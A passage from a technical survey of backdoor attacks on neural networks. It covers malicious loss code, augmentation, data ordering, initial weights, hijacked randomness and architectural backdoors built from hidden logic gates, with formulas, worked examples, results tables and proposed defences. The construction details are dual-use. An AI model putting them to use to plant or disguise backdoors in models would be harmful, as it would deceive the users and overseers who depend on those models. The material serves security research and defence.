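All these tests check the code's behaviour only on the inputs they supply, and a backdoor can stay inactive on all of them. A model with a dormant backdoor can update its weights properly, memorise a small batch and have correct gradients. A malicious model definition will give matching results on two chips, and an exact rerun will reproduce the backdoor. Even a second implementation without the backdoor will give matching results until somebody supplies the trigger.

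Random inputs are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is a block of nine pixels in one corner of a picture, each with an exact brightness out of 256 possible values, a random picture has a 1 in 256⁹ chance of containing it, or about 1 in 5 × 10²¹.

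## Backdoors planted by malicious training code

An attacker who cannot access the dataset can still plant a backdoor through the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced this idea, which they call code poisoning, and presented their attack at USENIX Security in 2021.

### The blind attack

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their attack blind because the attacker never sees the training examples, the learning rate or the finished model. The attacker does know the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data. The attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, and leaves the optimiser, the model definition and the dataset on disk as they were.

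For each batch, the malicious code first computes the ordinary loss, ℓ_m, on the real examples x and their labels y. It then makes triggered versions of the examples, x ⊕ t, and gives them the label c that the attacker wants. It runs the model on these too and computes a second loss, ℓ_m*, which is high when the model fails to answer c. Finally it returns a weighted sum of the two:

ℓ = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m*

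The rest of the program treats this number as an ordinary loss, so the victim's own training loop teaches the model both tasks.

The attacker must choose α₀ and α₁ without seeing how training goes. The model may not learn the backdoor if α₁ is too small, but a value that is too large may reduce clean accuracy and lead somebody to investigate. The right balance depends on the data and the model, and it can change during training.

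Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the code find the balance with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, an existing method for training one model on several tasks. The code computes the gradient of each loss separately, g_m and g_m*, and looks for the weighted sum with the smallest length:

minimise ‖α₀g_m + α₁g_m*‖², where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither is negative

Unless that smallest sum is zero, a small enough step against it lowers both losses. With two gradients there is a direct formula, whose result has to stay between 0 and 1:

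α₀ = g_m* · (g_m* − g_m) / ‖g_m − g_m*‖²

For example, a model with two weights might have gradients g_m = (2, 0) for the main task and g_m* = (−1, 1) for the backdoor. Decreasing the first weight lowers the main loss but raises the backdoor loss. The formula gives α₀ = 4/10 = 0.4, so α₁ = 0.6 and the combined gradient is (0.2, 0.6). A small step against this gradient, with step size η, lowers each loss by about 0.4η. With α₀ = α₁ = 0.5, the combined gradient would be (0.5, 0.5), and the same step would lower the main loss by about η but hardly change the backdoor loss.

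### What the blind attack achieved

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on four tasks. The largest used ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. There, they made a ResNet18 model label every picture containing the trigger as "hen". Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for a model without the backdoor, then for a model with it.

| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
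|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name Ed Wood | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

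Some of these backdoors made the model perform a different task rather than give a single wrong answer. In the number task, one pattern made the model multiply the two digits, so that 73 gave 21, and another made it add them, giving 10. In the face-counting task, the trigger made the model identify which of four chosen people was in the picture, so an attacker could learn who had been there from the published counts alone. This worked 62% of the time, less often than the other backdoors, but the model was not designed to recognise individuals.

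The automatic balancing helped less than one might expect from the theory. In the number task, which had one main loss and two backdoor losses, a fixed weight of 0.33 for each gave 94.5% clean accuracy and backdoor success rates of 94.0% and 93.1%. The automatic method raised these to 96.0%, 95.5% and 95.2%. A simpler attack with fixed weights might therefore work nearly as well on an easy task.

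The largest model in these experiments had 82 million weights. The results are convincing for image classifiers and small language models, but they don't establish how the attack would perform when training a large language model.

The attack also takes extra time and memory, because it adds one forward pass and two backward passes to each batch it affects. An attacker can reduce this overhead by waiting until the loss has almost stopped falling, or by affecting fewer batches. In the film review task, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed half the examples in 10% of the batches. Clean accuracy across their runs was 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack. A team that knew exactly how long a run should take might notice a slowdown, but hardware and batch size also affect running time, and many popular frameworks provide no figures for comparison.

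Later researchers have used altered training code to steal data. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes an attack on federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own machines and send the server only their updates. A malicious server that supplies the training code can alter it so that the server can reconstruct the users' data from those updates.

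### Checking the computation graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack evaded all three kinds of existing backdoor defence they tested. They propose a new defence based on the attack's extra forward pass. To compute gradients, the framework records every operation that led to the loss, and a second pass through the model adds a second set of operations to that record.

In one proposed defense, an expert builds the computation graph from trusted code, checks it and signs it. During training, a program compares the graph behind each loss value with the signed copy and requires an exact match. The program must check every iteration because the attack can succeed even if it runs only occasionally. Counting calls to the loss function would not be enough, because the malicious code can compute the loss without calling that function.

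The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and cannot alter the checking program or the signed graph. A compromised package with full access to the machine could alter both. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that malicious loss code could evade the check if it updated the model without changing the graph, though they know of no efficient way to do so.

They also considered certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an input will alter the model's answer. This could rule out a one-pixel trigger, but not a director's name in a review or a toy in a photograph, because those aren't small changes.

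### Augmentation code

Comparing graphs would not reveal an attack that alters training examples before they reach the model. Image models often train on randomly rotated, blurred or shifted copies of each picture, a practice called augmentation, which helps them handle new pictures. Developers commonly use other people's code for this.

*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a routine that rotated some training pictures by 45 degrees and changed their labels to class 0. It was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The trained model classified every rotated test picture as class 0. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 94.66%, compared with 94.43% for a model trained with non-malicious code.

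Anyone could discover this attack by looking at the augmented pictures and their labels, or by testing the model on tilted photographs. Rance and colleagues therefore tried hiding the backdoor inside a neural network that generates extra training pictures. Reading the routine's source code would not reveal it, because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's weights. But this backdoor was much easier to notice from the model's performance. On pictures of handwritten digits, the version with the highest attack success rate reduced clean accuracy from 99.25% to 83.30%.

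### The order of the training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without altering any picture or label by controlling which real examples the model trains on together. The optimiser receives only a batch's combined gradient, and very different batches can have similar gradients. Suppose a batch of examples containing the backdoor trigger would give some weight an average gradient of 3. Two real examples with gradients of 2 and 4 have the same average, so training on them would change the weight by the same amount.

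A real network has too many weights for an exact match of the gradient, so the attacker looks for a close one. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues sampled 300 random batches of genuine pictures at a time to find one whose gradient was close to that of a triggered batch. They trained an image model normally for ten passes through CIFAR-10 and then fed it ten of the selected batches.

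When the attacker could compute the model's own gradients, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of pictures containing the trigger. When the attacker had to estimate them from a second model trained alongside the first, the best figure was 68%. These rates varied widely with the chosen label, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 percentage points. Ordinary data poisoning had a success rate above 99%.

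The 68% figure is more relevant to a compromised data sampler, which normally has no access to the model. Even that rate required a conspicuous trigger, a flag-like pattern across the whole picture. With a pattern of nine white lines, the best success rates were 34% and 18%, while an untampered model would give the chosen label about 10% of the time by chance.

Data order is more effective for sabotage. When Shumailov and colleagues arranged the examples by how badly a second model predicted them, instead of shuffling them, the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. In one experiment they reordered the data only in the tenth pass, and accuracy was still 3% lower at the hundredth.

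Rance and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their code adjusted the strength of legitimate augmentations until a batch of correctly labelled pictures produced nearly the same gradient as a poisoned batch. The attack succeeded on 95.77% of pictures containing the trigger, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.83% to 79.10%.

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show the source of the randomness used to select batches. If a team records the seed and the order of the examples, it can regenerate the order with a clean copy of the sampler and compare it with the recorded order.

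### Initial weights

The code that generates a model's random starting weights can damage the model before it has processed any data. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, did this only by rearranging the initial weights. Their average and spread stayed the same, so a check of those statistics would find nothing unusual.

The attack exploits ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two neurons each receive two positive inputs, and the four available weights are 1, 2, −1 and −2. If the weights are arranged as (1, −2) and (2, −1), each neuron gives a nonzero output for some inputs. If they are arranged as (−1, −2) and (1, 2), the first neuron outputs zero for every input. It also gets no gradient, so training cannot correct its weights. Grosse and colleagues arranged the next layer to suppress most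 of the neurons that still worked, leaving the network with little capacity to learn.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack could limit accuracy to 50%, whereas an ordinary network easily exceeds 98%. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, since the model has no trigger.

Initial weights can contain a backdoor if training never changes them. Some models keep a first layer of fixed random weights and train only what comes after it. For such models, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random number generator. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would require breaking a well-studied cryptographic assumption or disproving a mathematical conjecture.

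*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. The attacker draws the first layer's weights so that a secret change to the input has almost no effect on that layer's output. For instance, a neuron with weights 0.6 and −0.4 gives 2.6 for the input (5, 1). Adding 2 to the first number and 3 to the second gives (7, 4), and the output is still 2.6, so the later layers receive the same value for both inputs. An attacker could use such a change to make a model fail to detect something it should.

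Anyone could find the secret in a layer this small, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that in a large layer, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can find a comparable change. If the layer reduces n inputs to m numbers, the attacker's advantage grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m. The statistical difference between the backdoored weights and honest ones shrinks roughly as √(m/n), so when n is much larger than m, even unlimited computing power would not reliably distinguish them.

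The proof applies only when the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, the first layer stays frozen, and the later layers neither stretch nor compress differences too much. Most networks train their first layer, so the proof does not cover them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* lists as a goal for further research a backdoor that starts in the random initial weights and persists through ordinary training.

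### Random numbers during image generation

Some attacks on random numbers act after training. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. In its deterministic mode, the initial noise and the text completely determine the picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that always returned numbers chosen by the attacker.

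When the user typed the text the attacker expected, the program produced exactly the attacker's picture in all 100 trials, with a similarity score of 1.00, the highest possible. With other text, the hijacked noise only influenced the result. Scores were between 0.22 and 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated random noise.

The attack can be detected, although You and colleagues call it inherently undetectable. Examining the weights would reveal nothing, because the attack leaves them untouched. But a user who ran the same text twice in the deterministic mode would get identical pictures from the fixed-noise version, and an engineer could compare the random number function with a clean installation. Retraining the model would not help, because the fault is in the software that runs it.

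The defence was to supply noise from a quantum device directly to the image generator, which lowered the similarity score on one version of Stable Diffusion to 0.18. The experiment doesn't show that quantum randomness is necessary, because noise from an ordinary generator in trusted code would also have bypassed the compromised function.

### Deliberate tampering with the optimiser

The blind attack does not change the optimiser, and no published work appears to demonstrate a backdoor planted by a malicious optimiser. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists the optimiser's choice and configuration among the places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, but none of the earlier attacks it describes tampers with the optimiser's code. Any assessment of this threat therefore has to start from what an optimiser can read and write.

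An optimiser reads the weights, the gradients and its own running averages, and it writes new weights. That is enough for sabotage. Suppose a malicious version of plain gradient descent multiplies the step for each layer k by an extra factor s:

w_k ← w_k − s_k·η·g_k

An optimiser that hasn't been tampered with behaves as if every s were 1. If s is 0 for one layer, that layer never changes, as happened when Simon's encoder was accidentally frozen.

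The loss may still look normal when the optimiser freezes some weights, because other weights can compensate. For example, suppose a two-layer model has one weight per layer, a and b, and predicts a·b·x. If a = b = 1 and x = 2, the prediction is 2. If the correct answer is 6 and the optimiser freezes a, training can still raise b to 3, which makes the prediction correct and the loss zero. In a larger network, the other layers may compensate only partly, as Simon's decoder did.

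A test that checks whether weights change during training would catch a layer whose updates are multiplied by 0, but not one whose updates are multiplied by 0.5. Comparing a single training step with a plain implementation of the published equations would catch both, provided the tampering was active at that step.

Planting a backdoor through an optimiser would be harder, because it receives no inputs or labels and so cannot compute the gradient of a triggered example as malicious loss code does. But it could write backdoored weights directly. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited weights without poisoning any data and achieved success rates above 96% across four datasets and four network designs. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes replacing a narrow part of a network with a small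 network that responds to the trigger. This attack requires knowledge of the network's design but not its gradients or weight values.

Together these results make a backdoor from a malicious optimiser plausible, though nobody has shown that one works in practice. The optimiser would have to infer the model's architecture, perhaps from the shapes of the weight tensors, and prevent later training steps from overwriting the backdoor.

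In the closest thing to a real case, someone at ByteDance allegedly reversed the sign of the update rule, which would be sabotage rather than a backdoor.

### Why retraining with clean code removes these backdoors

Loss code, data samplers and augmentation routines have no further effect once training ends, so any backdoor they plant has to be in the weights. With plain gradient descent, the final weights are the initial ones minus all the steps:

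w_final = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

In the blind attack, the gradient for each affected batch is α₀g_m + α₁g_m*, where g_m is the gradient for the main task and g_m* is the gradient for the backdoor task. If the owner replaces the malicious code and retrains from new random weights, the g_m* terms disappear and the model never learns the trigger. A backdoor in the model definition can remain after this retraining, because the owner reuses the same definition.

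Continuing to train the old weights with clean code is less reliable. Ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so their gradients may do little to change the model's response to it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite earlier attacks that trained models so that their backdoors would survive fine-tuning.

The owner also has to replace everything the malicious code may have left behind. Saved copies of augmented pictures could contain triggers and wrong labels. A frozen first layer needs new weights from a trustworthy random number generator, since a backdoor like the one Bogdanov and colleagues describe would otherwise remain. If the owner rebuilds the training environment from the same list of package versions without knowing which package was malicious, the second run will plant the backdoor again.

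## Backdoors built into the model's architecture

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) were the first to show that a backdoor in the model definition can survive retraining from scratch, in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They altered an image classifier so that a tiny checkerboard in the corner of a picture made its answers useless, and the backdoor still worked after they retrained the model on different data.

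### A path around the learned layers

AlexNet, the image classifier used to explain the design, has two main parts. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of features, and fully connected layers turn the features into one score per class. A pooling layer between them, which has no weights, averages neighbouring values to shrink the grid to a fixed size.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues replaced this pooling layer with one that also receives the original picture. The new layer contains a trigger detector, the part of an architectural backdoor that computes whether the trigger is present, and adds the detector's output to the pooled features. This output is close to zero for pictures without the trigger, so their features hardly change. When the trigger is present, the output is large enough to overwhelm the features, which leaves the remaining layers without useful input.

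The detector needs the original picture because the attacker doesn't know what weights the victim's convolutional layers will learn. No fixed formula could detect a checkerboard in the picture from the output of several layers with unknown weights.

### The checkerboard detector

The first version detected a block of 3 by 3 white pixels. If x is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, the detector computes this value for each pixel:

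(exp(βx) − δ)^α

Bober-Irizar and colleagues set β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10. A white pixel then produces a value of about 224, a pixel halfway between mid-grey and white 0.013, a mid-grey pixel 0 and a black pixel 0.01. The detector takes the smallest value in each block of nine pixels, so the result is large only if all nine are white.

This version had a weakness, because ordinary photographs contain white areas too. They set off the detector during training, and the network could learn to cancel its effect. The improved version therefore requires white and black pixels in the same block:

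A = avgpool((exp(βx) − δ)^α) · avgpool((exp(−βx) − δ)^α)

Here avgpool is the average over the block. The first factor is large if the block contains white pixels, and the second is large if it contains black ones. With the same settings as before, a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels gives factors of about 125 and 100, so A is about 12,400. In an all-white block the factors are 224 and 0.01, and A is only 2.3.

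The averages don't depend on how the pixels are arranged. A block with one white column and two black ones gives about 11,200, nearly as much as the checkerboard, so a sharp edge between pure black and pure white would also set off the detector. Such edges are presumably rare enough in small photographs for training to succeed, but they may help explain why the backdoor slightly reduced clean accuracy.

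### Results before and after retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested the backdoor in VGG-11, another standard image classifier. They compared it with two attacks that change weights: BadNets, an early data-poisoning attack, and the hand-edited weights of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin. For each attack they trained 50 models on CIFAR-10 and kept the best one, since an attacker could do the same.

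| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The last column shows accuracy on triggered pictures rather than an attack success rate because this attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts as a success.

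At this stage the architectural backdoor was no better than data poisoning, but it did better once the victim changed the weights. In one test, the attacker supplied a model that classified German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor remained.

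In their strictest test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained the backdoored models from new random weights to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating the training 50 times for each attack. The trigger then affected the models with BadNets or hand-edited backdoors no more than it affected a clean model. It cut the accuracy of the models with the architectural backdoor about eightfold, to the level of chance, and one of these models identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

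The detector adds the same disturbance each time, but the resulting class depends on the weights the later layers have learned, so the attacker had not chosen Will Smith as the output class. In the traffic-sign test, the class changed during fine-tuning.

### What the backdoor needs

Bober-Irizar and colleagues derive three requirements from these experiments:

- a direct path from the input through the detector to the output, so that no trainable layer can learn to cancel the signal;
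- a detector without weights, so that retraining cannot change what it detects;
- for a targeted attack, an asymmetry between the classes.

Their own design only partly meets the first requirement, because its signal passes through the fully connected layers, which have trainable weights. The design still works as long as the detector rarely fires during training, because training then does little to adapt the layers to its signal.

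The third requirement arises because a classifier's output layer treats all classes alike before training. Only the learned weights make one output stand for "car" and another for "frog", so an attacker who disturbs the features feeding all the outputs cannot know in advance which class will become more likely.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their backdoor could not be used for targeted attacks. In the conference version (2023), they made a targeted version by adding the backdoor's signal to a single output of their choice. After retraining from scratch, the model gave the chosen class for 100% of triggered pictures, whichever class they had picked. They kept the untargeted design for their main experiments because an unusual output layer is much easier to notice.

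Langford and colleagues identified other weaknesses in the checkerboard backdoor. It worked only some of the time, and training could disable it. It also used operations that ONNX, a common format for computation graphs, did not support, which would have been a problem for an attacker if the victim deployed the model in that format. And nobody had shown how to build a detector for any other pattern.

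### Logic gates from ordinary operations

The 2022 paper suggested that an attacker could build logic gates from functions that neural networks already use. Langford and colleagues built such gates in a paper they first released in 2024 and published at the SP conference in 2025.

Their basic gate is NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any logical function can be built from NAND gates alone. The gate needs only subtraction, addition and the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number:

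NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

| a | b | (1 − a) + (1 − b) | NAND(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other gates follow from it. NOT a is 1 − a, and AND(a, b) is 1 − NAND(a, b).

Suppose an attacker wants a detector that fires only when four inputs p, q, r and s are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The detector is:

v = AND(AND(p, 1 − q), AND(1 − r, s))

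For the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, both inner gates receive two 1s and return 1, so v = 1. If s changes to 0, the second inner gate returns 0 and so does the outer one. The other 14 combinations also give 0, because each puts a 0 into at least one inner gate. (The example printed in the paper is inconsistent. Its code detects the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, but the caption describes 1, 1, 1, 0.)

These gates work only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. An input of 0.9 counts as a mismatch, since AND(0.9, 1) = 1 − sign(0.1) = 0. Pixels have many brightness levels, so an image detector must first convert them to 0 or 1. For example, sign(ReLU(x − 0.5)) gives 1 for a pixel brighter than 0.5 and 0 for any other, also without weights.

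The detector's output then has to change the model's answer. In Langford and colleagues' example, the model subtracts its highest score from all its scores, which does not change the softmax probabilities. It then takes the lowest of the new scores, m, and adds (1 − m)·v to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

Suppose the scores are 2, 5 and 3, and the attacker has chosen the first class. After the subtraction they are −3, 0 and −2, so m = −3. If v = 0, the second class wins, as it should. If v = 1, the first score rises by 4 and the scores become 1, 0 and −2, so the first class wins.

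The chosen class wins whatever original scores the victim's weights produce. It starts at m or higher and therefore ends at 1 or higher, while every other class ends at 0 or lower.

An attacker can build NAND in forms that few people reading a model definition would recognise as a logic gate. Langford and colleagues ran a random search over common operations and found 1,067 exact constructions with four operations, along with 7,709 that were nearly exact. One near-exact version with three operations is cos(tan(min(a, sinh(b)))), which gives 1 for the first three rows of the truth table and 0.013 for the last.

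### Why retraining cannot remove the backdoor

Langford and colleagues also give a general argument for survival, which does not depend on how the attacker built the detector. Let f(x) be the original model's output, and let d(x) be a detector that returns the value v whenever the trigger is present. They turn it into a sharper detector d*:

d*(x) = (1 − ReLU(d(x) − v))^α · (1 − ReLU(v − d(x)))^α

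At least one of the two ReLU terms is always zero, so the formula reduces to:

d*(x) = (1 − |d(x) − v|)^α

If the trigger is present, d(x) = v and d* = 1. Otherwise d* should be close to 0. The backdoored model is:

f*(x) = f(x)·(1 − d*(x))

On an ordinary input, d* is 0 and f* equals f. On a triggered input, d* is 1 and the output is zero for every class, whatever the weights are. Softmax turns these equal scores into equal probabilities.

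Training on triggered examples with correct labels would not help either. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L for a weight w is:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂f* · (1 − d*(x)) · ∂f/∂w

The middle factor is zero when the trigger is present, so the gradient is also zero. For example, suppose a model predicts w·x, where x = 2 and the correct answer is 6. With the trigger, the output is 0 and the squared error is 36 for every value of w. The gradient is 2·(0 − 6)·(1 − 1)·2 = 0, which gives the optimiser no information about how to change w. The checkerboard backdoor lacks this protection because its signal passes through trainable weights that receive a gradient.

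Langford and colleagues require a large α and a detector that rarely returns v by accident. The attacker must also keep the detector's output d less than 2 away from v, a condition the paper does not spell out. Raising 1 − |d − v| to a large power brings it close to zero only if |d − v| is between 0 and 2. If v = 1 and an ordinary input gives d = 0.9, then d* with α = 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If another ordinary input gives d = 4, then d* is (−2)¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which would wreck the model's output. Logic gates meet the condition automatically, since they return only 0 or 1.

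The proof covers only changes to the weights. An exact detector may fail if the victim's program rescales or compresses pictures before they reach the model, because the pixels may no longer have the values the detector tests for. Langford and colleagues propose that victims defend themselves by putting a trainable layer in front of the model, which can distort the trigger in the same way.

### Effects on ordinary training

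A perfect detector returns exactly 0 on every ordinary input, so it changes neither the outputs nor the gradients. Langford and colleagues checked this by training models with and without backdoors from the same seed, using deterministic algorithms, and found that the final weights were identical to the last bit.

An attacker can also add an architectural backdoor to an already trained model. Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the same design. These versions lost no accuracy when their detectors were perfect.

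They also tried imperfect detectors, which return small values on ordinary pictures. Most of these had almost no effect even when the average false signal was 0.1. The worst was a backdoor that interfered with the network's intermediate results and lowered accuracy to 90.76%. An attacker can often reduce these false signals by scaling the detector's output so that the trigger gives 1, then raising it to a power. Cubing leaves 1 unchanged but reduces 0.1 to 0.001.

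*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a similar backdoor whose trigger people cannot see in the picture. It also works independently of the weights, and an attacker can add it to a trained model.

### Twelve types

Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors into 12 types by how they detect the trigger (two ways), how the signal travels (three paths) and what the attacker wants (two goals).

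A constant-based detector stores the trigger as fixed numbers in the model definition and compares the input with them. A suspicious reader might notice those numbers, so an operator-based detector computes the values it needs from ordinary operations instead of storing them. For example, it can compute x − x to get 0. The sigmoid function, common in neural networks, gives 0.5 for an input of 0, and adding two of these outputs gives 1.

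With a separate path, the signal bypasses the network's own layers and rejoins them near the end, as in the checkerboard backdoor. With a shared path, the signal travels through the same tensors as the data. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can destroy the picture's data at the start. Getting a chosen answer is much harder, because the attacker must replace that data with something the later layers will classify as the target class. An interleaved path leaves and rejoins the network several times, with a partial detector at each stage, so no single piece of code contains the whole backdoor.

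Langford and colleagues built all 12 types and tested them on CIFAR-10. Every type had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy. The table gives each type's extra running time and the number of lines of code it added to a minimal model definition.

| Path and goal | Operator-based detector | Constant-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, targeted | 11,380%, over 100 lines | 4.5%, over 100 lines |
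| Shared, untargeted | 3.5%, 6 lines | 4.4%, 8 lines |
| Separate, targeted | 6.0%, 7 lines | 4.6%, 8 lines |
| Separate, untargeted | 5.4%, 6 lines | 4.3%, 9 lines |
| Interleaved, targeted | 7.7%, 20 lines | 6.2%, 16 lines |
| Interleaved, untargeted | 8.0%, 22 lines | 6.4%, 15 lines |

The paper reports medians of 9 lines and 5.4% more running time, using the lower of the two middle values in each list. Averaging the two middle values, as is usual, gives 12 lines and 5.7%. Either way, most backdoor types are small additions to model definitions that can run to hundreds of lines. However, the operator-based, shared, targeted type made the model about 115 times slower and used a great deal of memory, so an attacker could not expect it to go unnoticed.

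The classification also shows that a detector does not need a direct path from the input. It can use any data that the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights. This includes the raw input and the output scores, since the attacker knows which class each score represents. One of Langford and colleagues' designs uses only the output scores and fires when a picture seems to share features of three particular classes. Features from a frozen, publicly available network would also work.

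### Backdoors found by architecture search

All these backdoors contain a deliberately designed detector, which a careful reader could in principle find. An attacker might avoid this by using neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best, to find a network design that is vulnerable without any added part. Designs found this way are often irregular, so an odd connection would not stand out.

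In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried and failed to find backdoored architectures automatically. They changed DARTS, an existing search method, to favour designs that performed worse when the trigger was present. The search found designs with a measurable difference on handwritten digits, but the difference was too small to change many predictions. Every design lost its backdoor within a few passes of fine-tuning, except those that needed impossible triggers, such as negative brightness in pictures whose pixels were all positive. The researchers concluded that DARTS could not express connections complicated enough for a backdoor.

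Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, had more success by replacing the fixed trigger with a different one for each image. In their attack, EVAS, a second neural network called a generator makes these triggers. The attacker searches for an architecture that such a generator can easily learn to fool and publishes it, and the victim then trains it on clean data.

Testing every design by training a model and a generator would take too long, so Pang and colleagues used a shortcut. They connected an untrained generator to an untrained model and calculated how the model's outputs would respond to small changes in the generator's weights. If J is the matrix of these responses, then the eigenvalues of J·Jᵀ indicate how fast gradient descent would reduce different parts of the generator's error. The score for a design is:

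κ = λ_max / λ_min

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If κ is 100, the slowest part of the error shrinks about 100 times more slowly than the fastest, and the generator is hard to train. If κ is 2, it learns easily. Pang and colleagues averaged over random weights for the model, so the score describes the design rather than one set of weights.

The designs came from a standard collection of 15,625, each with six connections and five possible operations per connection. Among 900 random designs, those with a low score κ tended to have high attack success rates, but κ was only weakly related to clean accuracy, which was between 80% and 95% for most designs. The search started with a group of random designs. At each step, it took the best of a small sample from the group, replaced one of its operations at random, and substituted the result for the oldest design.

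The table compares the winning design with ResNet18 and two random designs on CIFAR-10. For the third column, Pang and colleagues trained the generator against the finished model. For the last column, they kept that generator and retrained the model from new random weights.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Success against the original model | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 94.3% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
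| ResNet18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 31.2% |
| Random design 1 | 91.9% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Random design 2 | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.0% |

The 64.6% figure is more relevant to an attacker who has only published a design, because training the generator against the victim's finished model would require access to that model. A generator could also fool an ordinary ResNet18 in 59.7% of cases, even though nobody had tampered with it. EVAS therefore makes an existing weakness worse, whereas a logic-gate backdoor adds a behaviour that the clean model does not have.

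The advantage was smaller on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the success rate after retraining was 49.5% for EVAS and 44.4% for ResNet18.

Pang and colleagues suspect that certain combinations of operations create shortcuts for recognising triggers, but they did not establish this. When they tried 32 variants of the design that differed only in the sizes of some convolutions, the attack's success rate ranged from 48% to 87%. The vulnerability evidently depends on details that a reviewer would have no reason to question. A victim who made a small change to the design might therefore weaken the attack without knowing it.

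Pang and colleagues report that an attacker who also poisoned as little as 0.01% of the fine-tuning examples could raise the attack's success rate to 100%.

### Limits of the evidence

These experiments mostly used small image classifiers. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran their study in less than seven days on a machine with one graphics card. The argument that these backdoors survive does not depend on the size of the model, so there is no obvious reason why a logic-gate backdoor would stop working in a larger one. The measurements of accuracy and running time, however, may not carry over. Researchers have since built architectural backdoors into language models and into models that handle both images and text. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), only one of 14 reviewers found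 a backdoor.

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) credits Langford and colleagues with a 96.2% success rate after retraining on ImageNet. The 2024 version of Langford and colleagues' paper does not include that figure, and its main experiments used CIFAR-10.

The evidence that arbitrary triggers work is also limited. Langford and colleagues show how to build a detector for any pattern, but they used the checkerboard in all their performance tests. They also added it to image files, where an attacker controls every pixel. In their example of a sticker beside a licence plate, the detector would have to recognise the trigger despite changes in light, distance and camera angle. A detector that tolerated such changes would be more likely to fire by accident.

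No confirmed case of an attacker using an architectural backdoor is known. Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's scanner has flagged public models on Hugging Face, including a file called SoccerTwos, for suspicious structures. They call some of these findings confirmed examples in one passage, but acknowledge in another that no public analysis has shown that anyone could trigger them. It is therefore safer to treat these findings as unconfirmed.

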